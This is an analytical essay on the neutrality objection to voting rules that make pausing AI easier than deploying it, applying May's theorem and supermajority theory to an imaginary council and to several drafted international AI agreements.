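# The neutrality objection to voting rules that make pausing AI easier than deploying it

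## What the objection says

The neutrality objection is a criticism of voting rules that require more votes for one option than for its opposite. It can apply to taxes, juries or constitutions. In AI governance, it applies to proposals under which a group of states would need more votes to deploy a powerful AI system (allow its training or use) than to pause it (stop or withhold its training or use). According to the objection, such a rule partly decides the question before anyone votes, because it gives an advantage to people who already prefer a pause.

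### The eleven-member council

An imaginary council of eleven members illustrates the problem. Each member has one vote, and nobody abstains. Deploying a new AI system takes eight votes. Pausing a deployed system takes six, and resuming it takes eight.

Suppose deployment needs eight of eleven votes. If seven members want to deploy a new system and four do not, the system stays off. It also stays off if four want it and seven do not. The majority gets its way only when it wants a pause. *More on Supermajority Rules*, a Law & Liberty blog post by a defender of some such rules, describes the same pattern in public finance. If new spending needs three fifths of the votes, a majority smaller than that can block spending but cannot approve it.

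A proposal's threshold is the number or share of votes it needs to pass. In AI policy, "threshold" usually refers to computing power instead. Most of the proposals in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of suggested treaties, would regulate models whose training takes more than a certain amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act similarly sets a threshold of 10^25 arithmetic operations. The council's voting threshold is direction-dependent, meaning that it differs for an option and its opposite. Deploying requires eight votes, while pausing requires six.

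Under a simple majority, here six of eleven, the option with more votes wins. A supermajority is a threshold above one half, such as two thirds, which for eleven members means at least eight votes. Unanimity would require all eleven votes, giving each member a veto. A blocking minority is the smallest group that can stop a proposal from passing. Four members can block a deployment, because the other seven fall short of eight, while blocking a pause takes six.

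Real bodies mix these thresholds. In the Council of the European Union, ministers from the 27 member states vote on EU laws. According to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*, procedural questions need 14 states, about 80 per cent of legislation needs 15 states that also represent 65 per cent of the EU's population, and every state has a veto on sensitive matters such as foreign policy. Abstentions do not prevent a unanimous decision, but they count as votes against ordinary legislation, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*. The imaginary council has no abstentions, which keeps the arithmetic simple.

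The status quo is the state of affairs at the time of the vote. The default is the outcome that holds when no proposal reaches its threshold. The two coincide when the council votes on a new system, because the system is off and stays off if the vote fails. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, observe that the status quo is typically the default, but that the designers of a rule could make any option the default.

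Anyone drafting an AI treaty would have to choose what happens to its limits if the parties deadlock. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares ways an international cap on computing power for AI training might end. The cap could expire after a fixed period unless the signatories vote to extend it. Or the treaty could contain no condition for ending, in which case the general law of treaties would let the parties end it only if all of them consent. The status quo on the day of the vote is the same under both designs, a cap in force, but a deadlock would end the cap under the first and prolong it under the second.

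The same device would let four members of the council switch off a running system. If permission to run it lasted one year and took eight votes to renew, those four could refuse to renew it, without the six votes needed for a pause. Vermeule's *Submajority Rules* (2005) uses that name for rules that let a voting minority change the status quo. One of its examples is the right of a fifth of the members present in either house of the US Congress to force a roll-call vote. An agreement's voting thresholds can therefore mislead anyone who does not also check what happens when a vote fails.

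### Unequal options and unequal people

The objection is that the rule treats options unequally and therefore treats people unequally. These two claims need separate tests because someone can accept the first and reject the second.

The claim about options concerns neutrality. A rule is neutral if reversing every voter's preference also reverses the result, so neither option has an advantage because of its label. Neutrality is one of the conditions in Kenneth May's theorem about simple majority. List's *Social Choice Theory*, a survey of the formal study of collective decisions, includes supermajority rules with a default option among those that are not neutral. The council's rule is clearly not neutral, because the new system stays off whether the vote is seven to four for deploying it or seven to four against.

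List thinks a departure from neutrality may be justifiable where there is a presumption in favour of one option, such as the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. The writer at Law & Liberty holds that a breach of neutrality proves only that the rule needs a justification. Goodin and List place the burden on whoever wants the options treated differently, who must justify how large the difference is as well as which option it favours. A good argument for being more careful about deploying than about pausing would not explain why the council's threshold is eight rather than seven or ten.

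The claim about people starts from the fact that four members can defeat seven. In *Counting the Many*, a book on the origins and limits of supermajority rules, Schwartzberg argues that these rules weigh members' judgments unequally, which affronts their dignity and fails to respect them equally. One of her cases is a 2005 vote in British Columbia on a new electoral system. The proposal won in 77 of the 79 districts and took 57.7 per cent of the province-wide vote, but failed because it needed 60 per cent.

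An obvious reply is that the council's rule satisfies anonymity, since the result depends on how many members vote each way and not on who they are. The rule gives extra weight to a vote against a new deployment, whoever casts it, so a member who switches from supporting a deployment to opposing it is no longer at a disadvantage.

The claim about people needs another premise to survive this reply, namely that the same people will keep taking the same side. A member who wants a new system deployed needs seven allies, while one who wants it withheld needs three. If the sides never change, the rule burdens the first member more at every meeting, even though it doesn't name her. If members have no idea how they will judge the next system, the rule burdens nobody in particular. Countries with large AI industries can probably predict their own votes fairly well, so the premise has some force here,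 though how much is an empirical question.

Some democratic theorists would say the premise is unnecessary. Goodin and List cite the view that anonymity and neutrality together express a single idea, that a fair method treats each person's preference equally. On that view, a rule that satisfies only anonymity only partly meets that standard. The disagreement is about whether equal respect is owed just to persons or also to their preferences. Even Schwartzberg allows that unequal weight may have a moral or factual warrant in a few settings, including juries, though she denies that it has one in most.

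### Protecting what is in place, or favouring a pause

A status-quo rule, such as one requiring a two-thirds vote for any change, protects whatever is in place. A rule requiring eight votes to deploy and six to pause makes one specific option, deployment, harder to choose regardless of what is in place. People often object to both rules in the same words, but the two can give opposite results.

The table shows what the eleven members would decide under simple majority, under a rule requiring eight votes for any change, and under the council's own rule.

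| Members who favour deploying | Simple majority | Eight votes to change anything | Eight to deploy, six to pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 | System runs | System runs | System runs |
| 6 or 7 | System runs | Stays as it was | Stays as it was |
| 4 or 5 | System is off | Stays as it was | System is off |
| 0 to 3 | System is off | System is off | System is off |

If any change requires eight votes, the result depends on whether the system is already running whenever between four and seven members favour deploying. A majority of seven cannot deploy the system if it is off or pause it if it is running. The rule therefore protects an existing pause and an existing deployment equally.

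Under the council's own rule, six or seven members who want a system paused always get their way, while the same number who want it deployed get their way only if it is already running. This rule blocks majorities in half as many situations as the status-quo rule does, but every majority it blocks favors deployment.

The two rules can lead to different results for the same system over three meetings. At the first, the system is running and seven members favour it, so both rules leave it running. At the second, seven members want it paused. A rule requiring eight votes for any change would keep it running, but the council's rule pauses it. At the third, opinion has returned to where it began, with seven in favour, but that majority cannot undo the pause because the council's rule requires eight votes to restart the system.

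Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) accept in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that a legislature may sometimes make a measure hard to repeal, but they argue that such entrenchment should generally be symmetric, so that a measure that needs a supermajority to repeal also needed one to enact. They reason that requiring a supermajority for enactment improves the quality of the measures that pass. The council's pause fails this test because it takes six votes to adopt but eight to lift. It would meet the test if adopting it also took eight.

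The status-quo rule also fails strict neutrality, because when the system is off, a seven-to-four vote either way leaves it off. Telling the two rules apart requires reversing the starting position along with the preferences. If the system is off and seven members want to deploy it, both rules keep it off. If the system is on and seven members want to pause it, the status-quo rule keeps it on, which mirrors the first case. The council's rule switches it off, so the side that wants the system off gets its way in both cases.

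Both patterns exist outside AI. When an appeals court divides evenly, the lower court's ruling stands, whichever ruling it was. Goodin and List stress the word "whichever", since the practice favours the body that decided earlier rather than any particular outcome. Constitutional amendments are a common example of protecting what is in place. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* (2008) finds neutrality hard to dispute in elections, but grants that one might want constitutions to change only with overwhelming support.

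Tax rules show the other pattern. Arizona's constitution requires a two-thirds vote of each house for an act that brings a net increase in state revenue (Arizona Legislature, *Vote required to increase state revenues; application; exceptions*). The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Six Reasons Why Supermajority Requirements to Raise Taxes Are a Bad Idea* points out that where such rules cover the repeal of tax breaks, a simple majority can create a tax break but only a supermajority can end it. The council's pause is also easy to begin and hard to end.

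### Why anyone would want a lean towards pausing

Supporters of an unequal threshold for AI reply that a council can later release a system it wrongly paused, but may be unable to undo a wrong deployment. A status-quo rule does little to address that worry, because it would prevent a majority of seven from pausing a dangerous system once it was running.

The stakes in the proposals are correspondingly large. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want a global "pause button" that would restrict access to computing power, because they see a growing risk of catastrophic harm from large training runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), on AI chips that would enforce agreed rules, even suggests that giving every approving party a veto could be an advantage, since AI development could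 have "global and potentially existential implications for humanity". Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project led by democratic countries. Deployment would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, while the leadership of every founding member would have access to switches that shut down the data centres.

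A pause also has drawbacks. Finke, who favours an agreement, notes that broad limits would mean losing benefits of AI development, and that some actors might use resources to keep the limits in force even after safe development had become possible. Under the council's rule, those actors would need to persuade only four members.

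## What drafted AI agreements provide

The imaginary council has one threshold for deploying AI and another for pausing it. Real drafts, so far written by researchers rather than governments, use vote shares, signatures, vetoes and physical switches to divide the power to start and stop AI systems. Whether a draft favours a pause depends on who can block a start or a stop, which has to be worked out clause by clause.

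### Forethought's project: the United States, or any four founders

The project Forethought describes would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the proposal, expects many of its specifics to be wrong and offers them so that critics have something definite to improve.

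Countries get votes according to their shares in the organisation. The United States holds 52 per cent, and the other eight founders together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries that have agreed to stop training their own frontier models. The last 23 per cent is for sale to other countries and to companies, though companies get no votes.

Most decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has by itself. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The major decisions most relevant here are the AI's alignment target (the goals and limits its developers train into it), the release of a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), and deployment.

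The United States can therefore block a deployment alone, because everyone else together has 48 per cent of the votes. Any four founders can also block it, because that leaves five, one short of the required six. If the eight smaller founders split their 15 per cent equally, four of them could block it with 7.5 per cent of the votes. A majority for deployment is hard to assemble because all nine founders together have 67 per cent, barely two thirds. If one of the smaller founders dissents, the United States has to find votes outside the founding group.

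This arithmetic assumes that every share carries a vote. Before the organisation sells any of the last 23 per cent, or if companies buy all of it, voting shares make up only 77 per cent of the total. If the two-thirds rule counts only those shares, the United States has 52 of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and meets the threshold alone. Only the requirement that the founders agree would then prevent it from deploying a system on its own authority. MacAskill includes that requirement in his summary of the proposal but leaves it out of the draft treaty in his appendix, which requires only two thirds of the votes and so would not let four small founders block any decision.

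Pausing a training run is not on the appendix's list of major decisions, so pausing and resuming both seem to be ordinary questions, which the United States could settle alone. The rule for training is therefore neutral, since stopping is exactly as easy as continuing. It is not anonymous, because the result depends on how one particular member votes. The project's responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties further development to safety measures, might limit American control, because a supermajority must agree to it. If the policy required a pause at some level of capability, the United States would presumably need other countries' votes to rewrite it.

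It is unclear what vote is needed to withdraw a system already in use. MacAskill's summary lists "deployment decisions" as major, which could include withdrawals. If it does, deploying and withdrawing a system require the same vote, and four founders could block either. The appendix lists only the narrower decision of when to deploy a model, so withdrawal may be an ordinary decision. Withdrawal would then be easier than deployment, because the United States could order it alone, while deploying takes the United States, at least five other founders and some further votes.

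Existing practice supports the first reading. In Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review, the strictest thresholds usually apply to particular subjects, such as money, security or amendments. The International Monetary Fund, for instance, requires 85 per cent of votes for any change to its members' quotas, whether an increase or a cut. MacAskill's own reason for the two-thirds rule also supports this reading. He presents the rule as a constraint on American power, and smaller countries might want that protection whether the United States proposes to switch a system on or off. But he also wants the project to be able to slow down, and thinks that even a pause of a few months could be very valuable. A rule that let four founders prevent a withdrawal would make that harder.

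In one respect, the draft treaty makes stopping harder than proceeding. Members promise not to use more than 10^27 operations to train a model outside the project unless the organisation approves. Approval is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently grant it alone. Enforcing the agreement is on the list and requires a two-thirds majority. A bare majority could therefore permit a large training run but could not act against a member that started one without permission, and the United States could block enforcement against itself.

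### Switches and keys

The data centres' kill switches could matter more than the votes. MacAskill does not specify whether the leader of one founding country could use them alone, and his draft treaty omits them. If one leader could, a founder with about 2 per cent of the votes could shut down a system that holders of the other 98 per cent wanted to keep running.

MacAskill wants to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. He concedes that the United States might refuse such an arrangement and mentions a milder one, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. One country could then reduce the project's computing power but not end the project.

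If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt its models' weights and give each founder a part, with six founders needed to decrypt them. Any four founders could block decryption by refusing, so the smaller founders would have a physical version of their veto over deployment even if the treaty omitted it. Encryption alone would not secure the American veto, because the six need not include the United States.

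MacAskill borrowed much of the design from Intelsat, the international organisation that ran communications satellites, but not its most unusual voting rule. According to Forethought, substantive decisions under Intelsat's interim agreements needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The United States needed some European support to reach the first threshold but not the second, so the European members could delay a decision but not prevent it. Intelsat later changed to a two-thirds rule.

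### The US–China draft: one veto, both ways

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic, has published a draft with the opposite aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting progress towards AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations.

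Article III creates an Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General. The council makes all its "proactive" decisions by consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Under Article IV, a training run in the middle range can start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the training facility have both approved it in writing. Inspectors from either country can refuse or demand changes, so one country can block a new run.

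One member can also block a pause. If monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body can order a run to pause until it considers the run safe. But Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body, with no exception for pause orders. Suppose the United States and China both approve an American company's run, and a month later the technical body orders a pause. As worded, the article would let the United States veto the order, and the run would continue even if China wanted it paused.

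Emergency limits have a similar weakness. If delay would create a security risk, the Director-General can change the computing limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it by consensus. If the Director-General lowered the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, either government could restore the old limit thirty days later by withholding approval. The wording does not make clear whether a member could veto the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed.

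The table sets out what follows when the two governments disagree and each uses the powers it has.

| Decision | Result of a disagreement | What the clause favours |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run in the middle range | The run does not start | Status quo |
| Pause a run under way | The run continues | Status quo |
| Lift a pause already in force | The run stays paused | Status quo |
| Keep an emergency limit beyond thirty days | The earlier limit returns | Status quo before the emergency |
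| Amend the agreement, in either direction | The text stays as it is | Status quo |
| Allow an exception to the ban, such as a medical system | The ban applies | Status quo |
| Impose an emergency limit for the first thirty days | The new limit applies, unless the veto reaches it | Change, in practice usually a tighter limit |
| Halt a run discovered above the permitted limits | The run must halt, without a council vote | Pausing |

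For most of these decisions, the draft works like the rule that requires eight of eleven votes for any change. Its consensus rule applies to tightening and loosening alike, though it can look like a preference for pausing because the agreement starts from a ban, which the rule protects. Scher and colleagues count this protection as an advantage, since consensus helps the agreement withstand short-term pressure to relax its limits. They also want careful review to prevent overzealous officials from imposing misguided restrictions. The consensus rule serves both purposes, but a rule that made tightening easier than loosening would not.

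The draft leans towards pausing when the governments are passive. A new run needs both governments' signatures, whereas a pause order from the technical body needs neither and stands until one of them objects. To lean towards pausing when they openly disagree too, the draft would have to exempt pause orders from the veto. Starting a run would then still take both governments, but neither could prevent a pause.

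Keeping a numerical limit unchanged also doesn't keep risk at its existing level, because better training methods let the same amount of computation produce more capable AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years while the council was deadlocked, a training run of 10^24 operations would produce a system that previously required nine times as many. The draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research into better training methods, but if some of that research continued anyway, the power to veto lower limits would increasingly favour the side that wanted to proceed.

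### Stopping without the council

The council's consensus rule can also protect a member that cheats. A challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the agreement of every council member. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own facilities.

The draft makes up for this outside the council. Article XII lets any party act alone on credible evidence that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Permitted measures include sabotaging computer systems, seizing chips and destroying data centres by military force. Except in emergencies, a government should first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. If a finding of misuse requires consensus, as other proactive decisions do, the United States or China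 could block a finding against itself.

Article XII of the draft treats the two options unequally. It lets one government act alone to stop a project it regards as dangerous, but no clause lets one government make a project go ahead. The neutrality objection is stronger against this article than against the voting rules, because a government can use force without a vote. But the article applies only to breaches of the agreement, so it would be hard to invoke against a run that both inspectors had approved, even if one government later vetoed a pause.

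A country that left the agreement would not regain its freedom to train, either. It may withdraw with twelve months' notice, but during that year it must surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues also discuss two stronger measures but leave them out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or manufacturers could build chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their permission. Either measure would let one government switch off computing power that the other wanted to use, without a council decision that anyone could veto.

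All these counts change if the council grows. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a shorter account of the agreement, describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China. If India or the United Kingdom joined, it would gain a veto over both relaxing and tightening limits. One member could still block a decision, but more governments would have that power. Scher and colleagues favour a small council because fewer members make the agreement easier to adapt.

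### Eight votes to tighten, ten to make an exception

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), comes much closer to the disputed rule. It has the same computing limits as the US–China draft, but its fifteen-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the parties elect for two-year terms. Each member has one vote, and none has a veto.

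The Director-General can change a limit for thirty days in an emergency. To keep the change in force, the council first seeks consensus and, if it finds none within 24 hours, votes by simple majority. An exception allowing someone to train above the ban threshold requires a two-thirds vote. If all fifteen members vote, keeping a tighter limit takes eight votes and allowing an exception takes ten, so six members can block an exception, but ending the tighter limit takes eight.

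This is a direction-dependent threshold, though a milder one than the imaginary council's, because the gap is two votes in both bodies and two is a smaller share of fifteen than of eleven. The draft requires a majority for tightening, however many members are present. A quorum is ten members, so six votes could be enough to keep an emergency limit if only ten attended. The draft is unclear about whether "two thirds" refers to the members present, in which case seven votes would then be enough for an exception, or to the whole council, in which case they would not.

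The council can avoid the higher voting threshold by raising the general limit instead of granting an exception. The Director-General can propose changes to the general limits, and the council decides by majority wherever the treaty sets no other threshold. If the Director-General proposed it, eight members could therefore raise the ban's limit from 10^24 to 10^25 operations for everyone, while allowing a single medical system above 10^24 requires ten. Supporters of caution would presumably want the reverse, or at least a two-thirds requirement for raising the general limit too.

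The two related drafts also treat official silence differently, which a comparison of their required majorities alone would not show. In the fifteen-member version, a developer that reports a run in the middle range may go ahead if the agency does not respond within thirty days. The agency can extend the period as often as it likes, and the developer's government can appeal against excessive delay. In the US–China draft, the same run cannot start until both inspectors have signed. If overworked officials failed to respond, the run could therefore proceed under the first draft but not the second, although both have the same purpose and computing limits.

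### Deadlines and burdens of proof

A draft can also favour proceeding by setting a deadline. Finke recommends that a cap on training end after five years. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for safely relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the cap by two years or to terminate it. On the most natural reading, a deadlock ends the cap, so a single signatory that wanted to resume training could do so by refusing both the conditions and the extension. In Finke's example, the signatories are the NATO countries and China, and any of them could do this.

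Finke acknowledges that unanimous agreement may be too much to expect and suggests, as a variation, that agreement among a designated group of signatories could be enough to move to the next phase. The choice of group would then matter as much as the number of votes. Finke also points out that a condition for ending the limits can itself give a country a veto. If the limits could end only once a particular country had joined a global AI project, that country could prolong them by not joining.

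Some proposals place unequal burdens on pausing and deploying without counting votes. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It sets two conditions for lifting the ban, according to the 2026 conference version of the paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues: a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The statement requires no comparable consensus before the prohibition begins.

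The statement gives no figures for "broad" or "strong" either, so nobody can calculate how large a minority could block the lifting of the ban. Slightly more than a tenth of scientists could keep it in place if a broad consensus meant nine in ten, but it would take more than a third if it meant two thirds. A government that adopted the statement would also have to decide whose opinions counted. Finke considers giving that judgement to a council of experts but notes that signatories might be more or less cautious than the experts, or worry about different risks. They might then refuse to join an agreement that bound them to the experts' view.

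The burden of proof can matter as much as a supermajority because tests of AI systems are often inconclusive. *International Agreements on AI Safety* contrasts two approaches. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have proposed a treaty of their own, want developers to provide positive evidence that a system is safe. Luca Righetti, who studies how to test for dangerous capabilities, assumes that policymakers will have to show that it is dangerous. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since it may answer difficult biology questions and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. When tests are inconclusive, the system stays off if the developer has to prove safety but can run if the government has to prove danger.

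National laws also have to assign this burden. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 would require independent audits and transparency reports from large AI developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Neither requirement would make developers get permission before releasing a model. If a law did require approval before release, a regulator's indecision would keep the model off the market, whereas the model would stay available if the government had only a power to block it.

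## What May's theorem proves about unequal thresholds

The neutrality objection takes its name from one of the four conditions in May's theorem. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets all four. The result became a standard argument in political theory. Goodin and List (2004), in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule*, trace it through the main works on democracy, including Robert Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics*, where it is the second of four justifications for majority rule. A rule that requires more votes to deploy an AI system than to pause it violates at least one of May's conditions.

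For the eleven-member council, the conditions are:

1. Decisiveness: every possible combination of votes has exactly one result, which can be deploy, pause or undecided.
2. Anonymity: if members trade votes with one another, the result stays the same.
3. Neutrality: if every member switches sides, the result switches too, and an undecided result stays undecided.
4. Positive responsiveness: if a member moves towards an option that was winning or level, that option wins.

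May summarised his theorem as showing that any rule other than simple majority will give no definite result in some situation, favour one person, favour one option, or fail to respond positively to what people prefer (reproduced in Hansen 2009, *Kenneth O. May*).

### From four conditions to one rule

The proof is easiest to follow if one council member abstains, so that the other ten can split evenly. *May's Theorem*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Georgia, does the same with seven voters.

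Suppose five members vote to deploy, five vote to pause and one abstains. Under anonymity, the result can depend only on these three numbers, not on who cast each vote. If the result were to deploy, neutrality would require a pause when all ten voters switched sides. But the numbers would still be five, five and one, so anonymity would require the same result as before. The result therefore cannot be to deploy. The same reasoning rules out a pause, so the result must be "undecided".

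If the abstaining member now votes to deploy, then by positive responsiveness that vote breaks the tie, and deployment wins six to five. It still wins as more members switch to it, at seven to four, eight to three and so on. Since a six-to-five vote for deploying means that the system runs, neutrality requires that a six-to-five vote for pausing means that it is off. The same argument, starting from other even splits such as four votes each with three abstentions, shows that the option with more votes wins in all the remaining cases.

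Counting the rules that remain after each condition is applied shows how much that condition excludes. With no abstentions, eleven members can vote in 2,048 ways, and a rule can assign any of three results to each. The formula in *A tour of social choice theory* (Manning, 2025) therefore gives 3 to the power of 2,048 possible rules, a number with 978 digits.

| Conditions imposed so far | Rules left for eleven members |
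|---|---|
| One result for every combination of votes | about 10^977 |
| Anonymity as well | 531,441 |
| Neutrality as well | 729 |
| An extra vote never harms an option | 7 |
| One changed vote always breaks an undecided result | 1 |

The last two rows are the two halves of positive responsiveness. Seven rules remain before the final step. Six of them require the same number of votes to deploy as to pause, with thresholds ranging from six to eleven, and the seventh never decides anything. If the threshold is seven, the matter is undecided with either five or six supporters of deployment, so a member whose support raises the count from five to six doesn't change the result. Only a threshold of six avoids this.

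Manning drops the tie-breaking half of positive responsiveness and forbids undecided results instead. Simple majority is again the only rule that qualifies when the number of voters is odd, but no rule qualifies when it is even, because an even split cannot have a winner.

The Executive Council of the draft US–China agreement has two members, so a simple majority requires both votes and is the same rule as consensus. The draft's consensus rule therefore meets all four of May's conditions. Any advantage the draft gives to pausing or proceeding comes from its clauses on what happens when the two governments disagree.

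### Which condition the council breaks

In May's model, the outcome depends only on the current votes. The eleven-member council's decisions also depend on whether a system is already running, so the theorem applies to them only once that starting position is fixed.

When the vote is on a new system, every combination of votes has a result, the result doesn't depend on who cast which vote, and an extra supporter never makes deployment less likely. The rule fails only neutrality, and only in close votes. Reversing every vote reverses the result at eight to three, but not at seven to four or six to five. Hansen's slides use a two-thirds requirement for one option as the example of a rule that violates only neutrality.

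The council decides whether to pause a running system by simple majority, which satisfies all of May's conditions. The system goes off if six members want it off and stays on if six want it on. The objection therefore applies only to the eight votes needed to start or restart a system. The council could meet it by lowering that number to six, which would not make a pause any harder.

One can also describe both votes as a single rule and count the result as undecided whenever the system stays as it was. The council then pauses with up to five supporters of deployment, deploys with eight or more, and is undecided with six or seven. This rule violates positive responsiveness as well as neutrality, because the result stays undecided when support for deployment rises from six to seven.

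### Two thresholds and their sum

In *Special Majorities Rationalized*, Goodin and List identify all the rules that satisfy May's other conditions when neutrality and the tie-breaking requirement are dropped. Anonymity still means that the result depends only on how many members support deployment. Because an extra vote never harms an option, the result can move only one way as that number rises, from pause through undecided to deploy. Each rule therefore consists of two thresholds, one for each option. For eleven members, there are 91 such rules, including some with thresholds that are impossible to reach.

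A drafter can work out how any pair of thresholds behaves by adding them. Suppose the council has n members, none of whom abstains, and a pause needs p votes and a deployment d. If x members support deployment, a motion to deploy passes when x is at least d. A motion to pause passes when n − x is at least p, that is, when x is at most n − p.

If p + d = n + 1, then n − p is one less than d. Every number of supporters of deployment is therefore either high enough to deploy or low enough to pause, and never both, so one side always wins.

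If the sum is larger, there is a gap between the two thresholds in which neither motion passes and the existing state persists. The gap contains p + d − n − 1 possible numbers of supporters. For the council, that is 6 + 8 − 11 − 1 = 2, namely six and seven supporters.

If the sum is smaller than n + 1, the thresholds overlap and both motions can pass. Suppose one member can pause a system and eight can deploy it. With eight, nine or ten supporters of deployment, the council can vote to run the system and a single opponent can stop it, so whether it runs depends on which motion passed last. The rules on reopening a question then matter more than the thresholds. If every pause had to last six months, a member who moved a new one after each restart could keep the system off almost permanently. Forethought's proposal leaves open the possibility of a kill switch that one founding country could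 use alone, which would have much the same effect. Such rules fall outside Goodin and List's family and violate even the first of May's conditions, because the same votes can have two results.

| Votes to pause | Votes to deploy | Sum | What happens with eleven members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 12 | One side always wins, and neither has an advantage |
| 5 | 7 | 12 | One side always wins, with an advantage for pausing |
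| 4 | 8 | 12 | One side always wins, with a larger advantage for pausing |
| 6 | 8 | 14 | With 6 or 7 supporters of deployment, the existing state persists |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | With 4 to 7 supporters, the existing state persists |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | With 8 to 10 supporters, both motions can pass |

The sum of the thresholds measures how often the council gets stuck, and the difference between them measures how far the rule favours one option. A drafter can change either without changing the other. Thresholds of five votes to pause and seven to deploy keep the two-vote advantage for pausing but remove the deadlock. Five members could then switch off a running system that six wanted to keep, but seven could start a new system, which they cannot do under the council's present rule.

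### A veto over one option is a power to impose the other

Supermajority rules appeal to many people because they protect minorities. Goodin and List prove that no rule can be neutral, give a minority a veto and also avoid undecided outcomes when one option has more votes than the other, although a rule can have any two of these features.

Suppose any four members of the council can block a deployment. If the rule is neutral, any four can also block a pause. Now suppose seven members support deployment and four oppose it. The four block the deployment and the seven block the pause, so neither passes, even though a majority supports deployment. Simple majority rule avoids this deadlock by giving minorities no veto. An ordinary supermajority rule with a default avoids it by abandoning neutrality.

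If a rule always produces a decision unless the vote is tied, the smallest group that can block a deployment and the smallest that can block a pause must together number at least n. The council's blocking minorities are four and six, which add up to ten, one short of eleven. Some votes must therefore leave the council undecided, as those with six or seven supporters do.

Suppose the members wanted to keep the four-member veto over deployment but always reach a decision. Deploying would then have to require eight votes and pausing four, so blocking a pause would take eight members. The four who could block a new system could also shut down a running one. Advocates of minority vetoes usually present them as defensive. A veto over new deployments can be defensive if a failed vote leaves running systems alone, but not if every vote must end in a decision, because blocking one option then imposes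 the other.

This changes how one should judge the council's middle band. Keeping the existing state there prevents four or five members from shutting down a system that six or seven want, although it looks like a defect because the council fails to act on its members' wishes. A council that kept the threshold of eight for new systems but removed the deadlock would be less neutral.

### The same high threshold for both options

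Goodin and List favour a different compromise, a symmetrical supermajority, when minorities on both sides deserve protection. Each option needs the same high number of votes, and no option wins by default. The council could, for example, require eight votes to deploy and eight to pause. This rule is neutral, and any four members can block either motion.

The rule's drawback is that the council would choose nothing if four to seven members supported deployment. If only four did, four more would have to change their minds before the council chose to deploy. Goodin and List show that this is a general trade-off: the smaller the group with a veto, the more votes it can take to end a deadlock.

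A deadlocked council still produces an outcome. Goodin and List quote the political scientist Douglas Rae, who challenged people who think decisions can be postponed to explain to a pregnant woman how a legislature could postpone deciding whether abortion is legal. Their own example is Ukraine's 1994 parliamentary election. To win a seat, a candidate needed the support of more than half of all registered voters, including those who stayed at home. Turnout was low and many seats remained empty. The vacancies helped the Communist Party and the old Soviet elite, although no rule favoured the party by name.

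An AI system is also either running or not while the council is deadlocked, so another clause of the treaty must still set the default that the symmetrical rule was meant to abolish. If the treaty permits whatever the council has not forbidden, the system stays on. If it forbids whatever the council has not approved, the system stays off. If it protects whichever state exists at the time, the result is the rule requiring eight votes for any change.

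Goodin and List accept this and look for better ways to settle what the vote leaves open. One is to hand the question to a lower level of government, as federations often do. They cite the US Supreme Court, which refused either to establish or to prohibit a right to physician-assisted suicide, leaving the matter to the states. They think this is fairer than a default because somebody has to make a decision and defend it. For AI, the lower level would be national governments, each deciding for itself. That would suit a system whose effects stay within one country. But if a system could cause harm abroad, the governments that wanted it would deploy it and the others would bear the risk, so a deadlock would in effect permit deployment.

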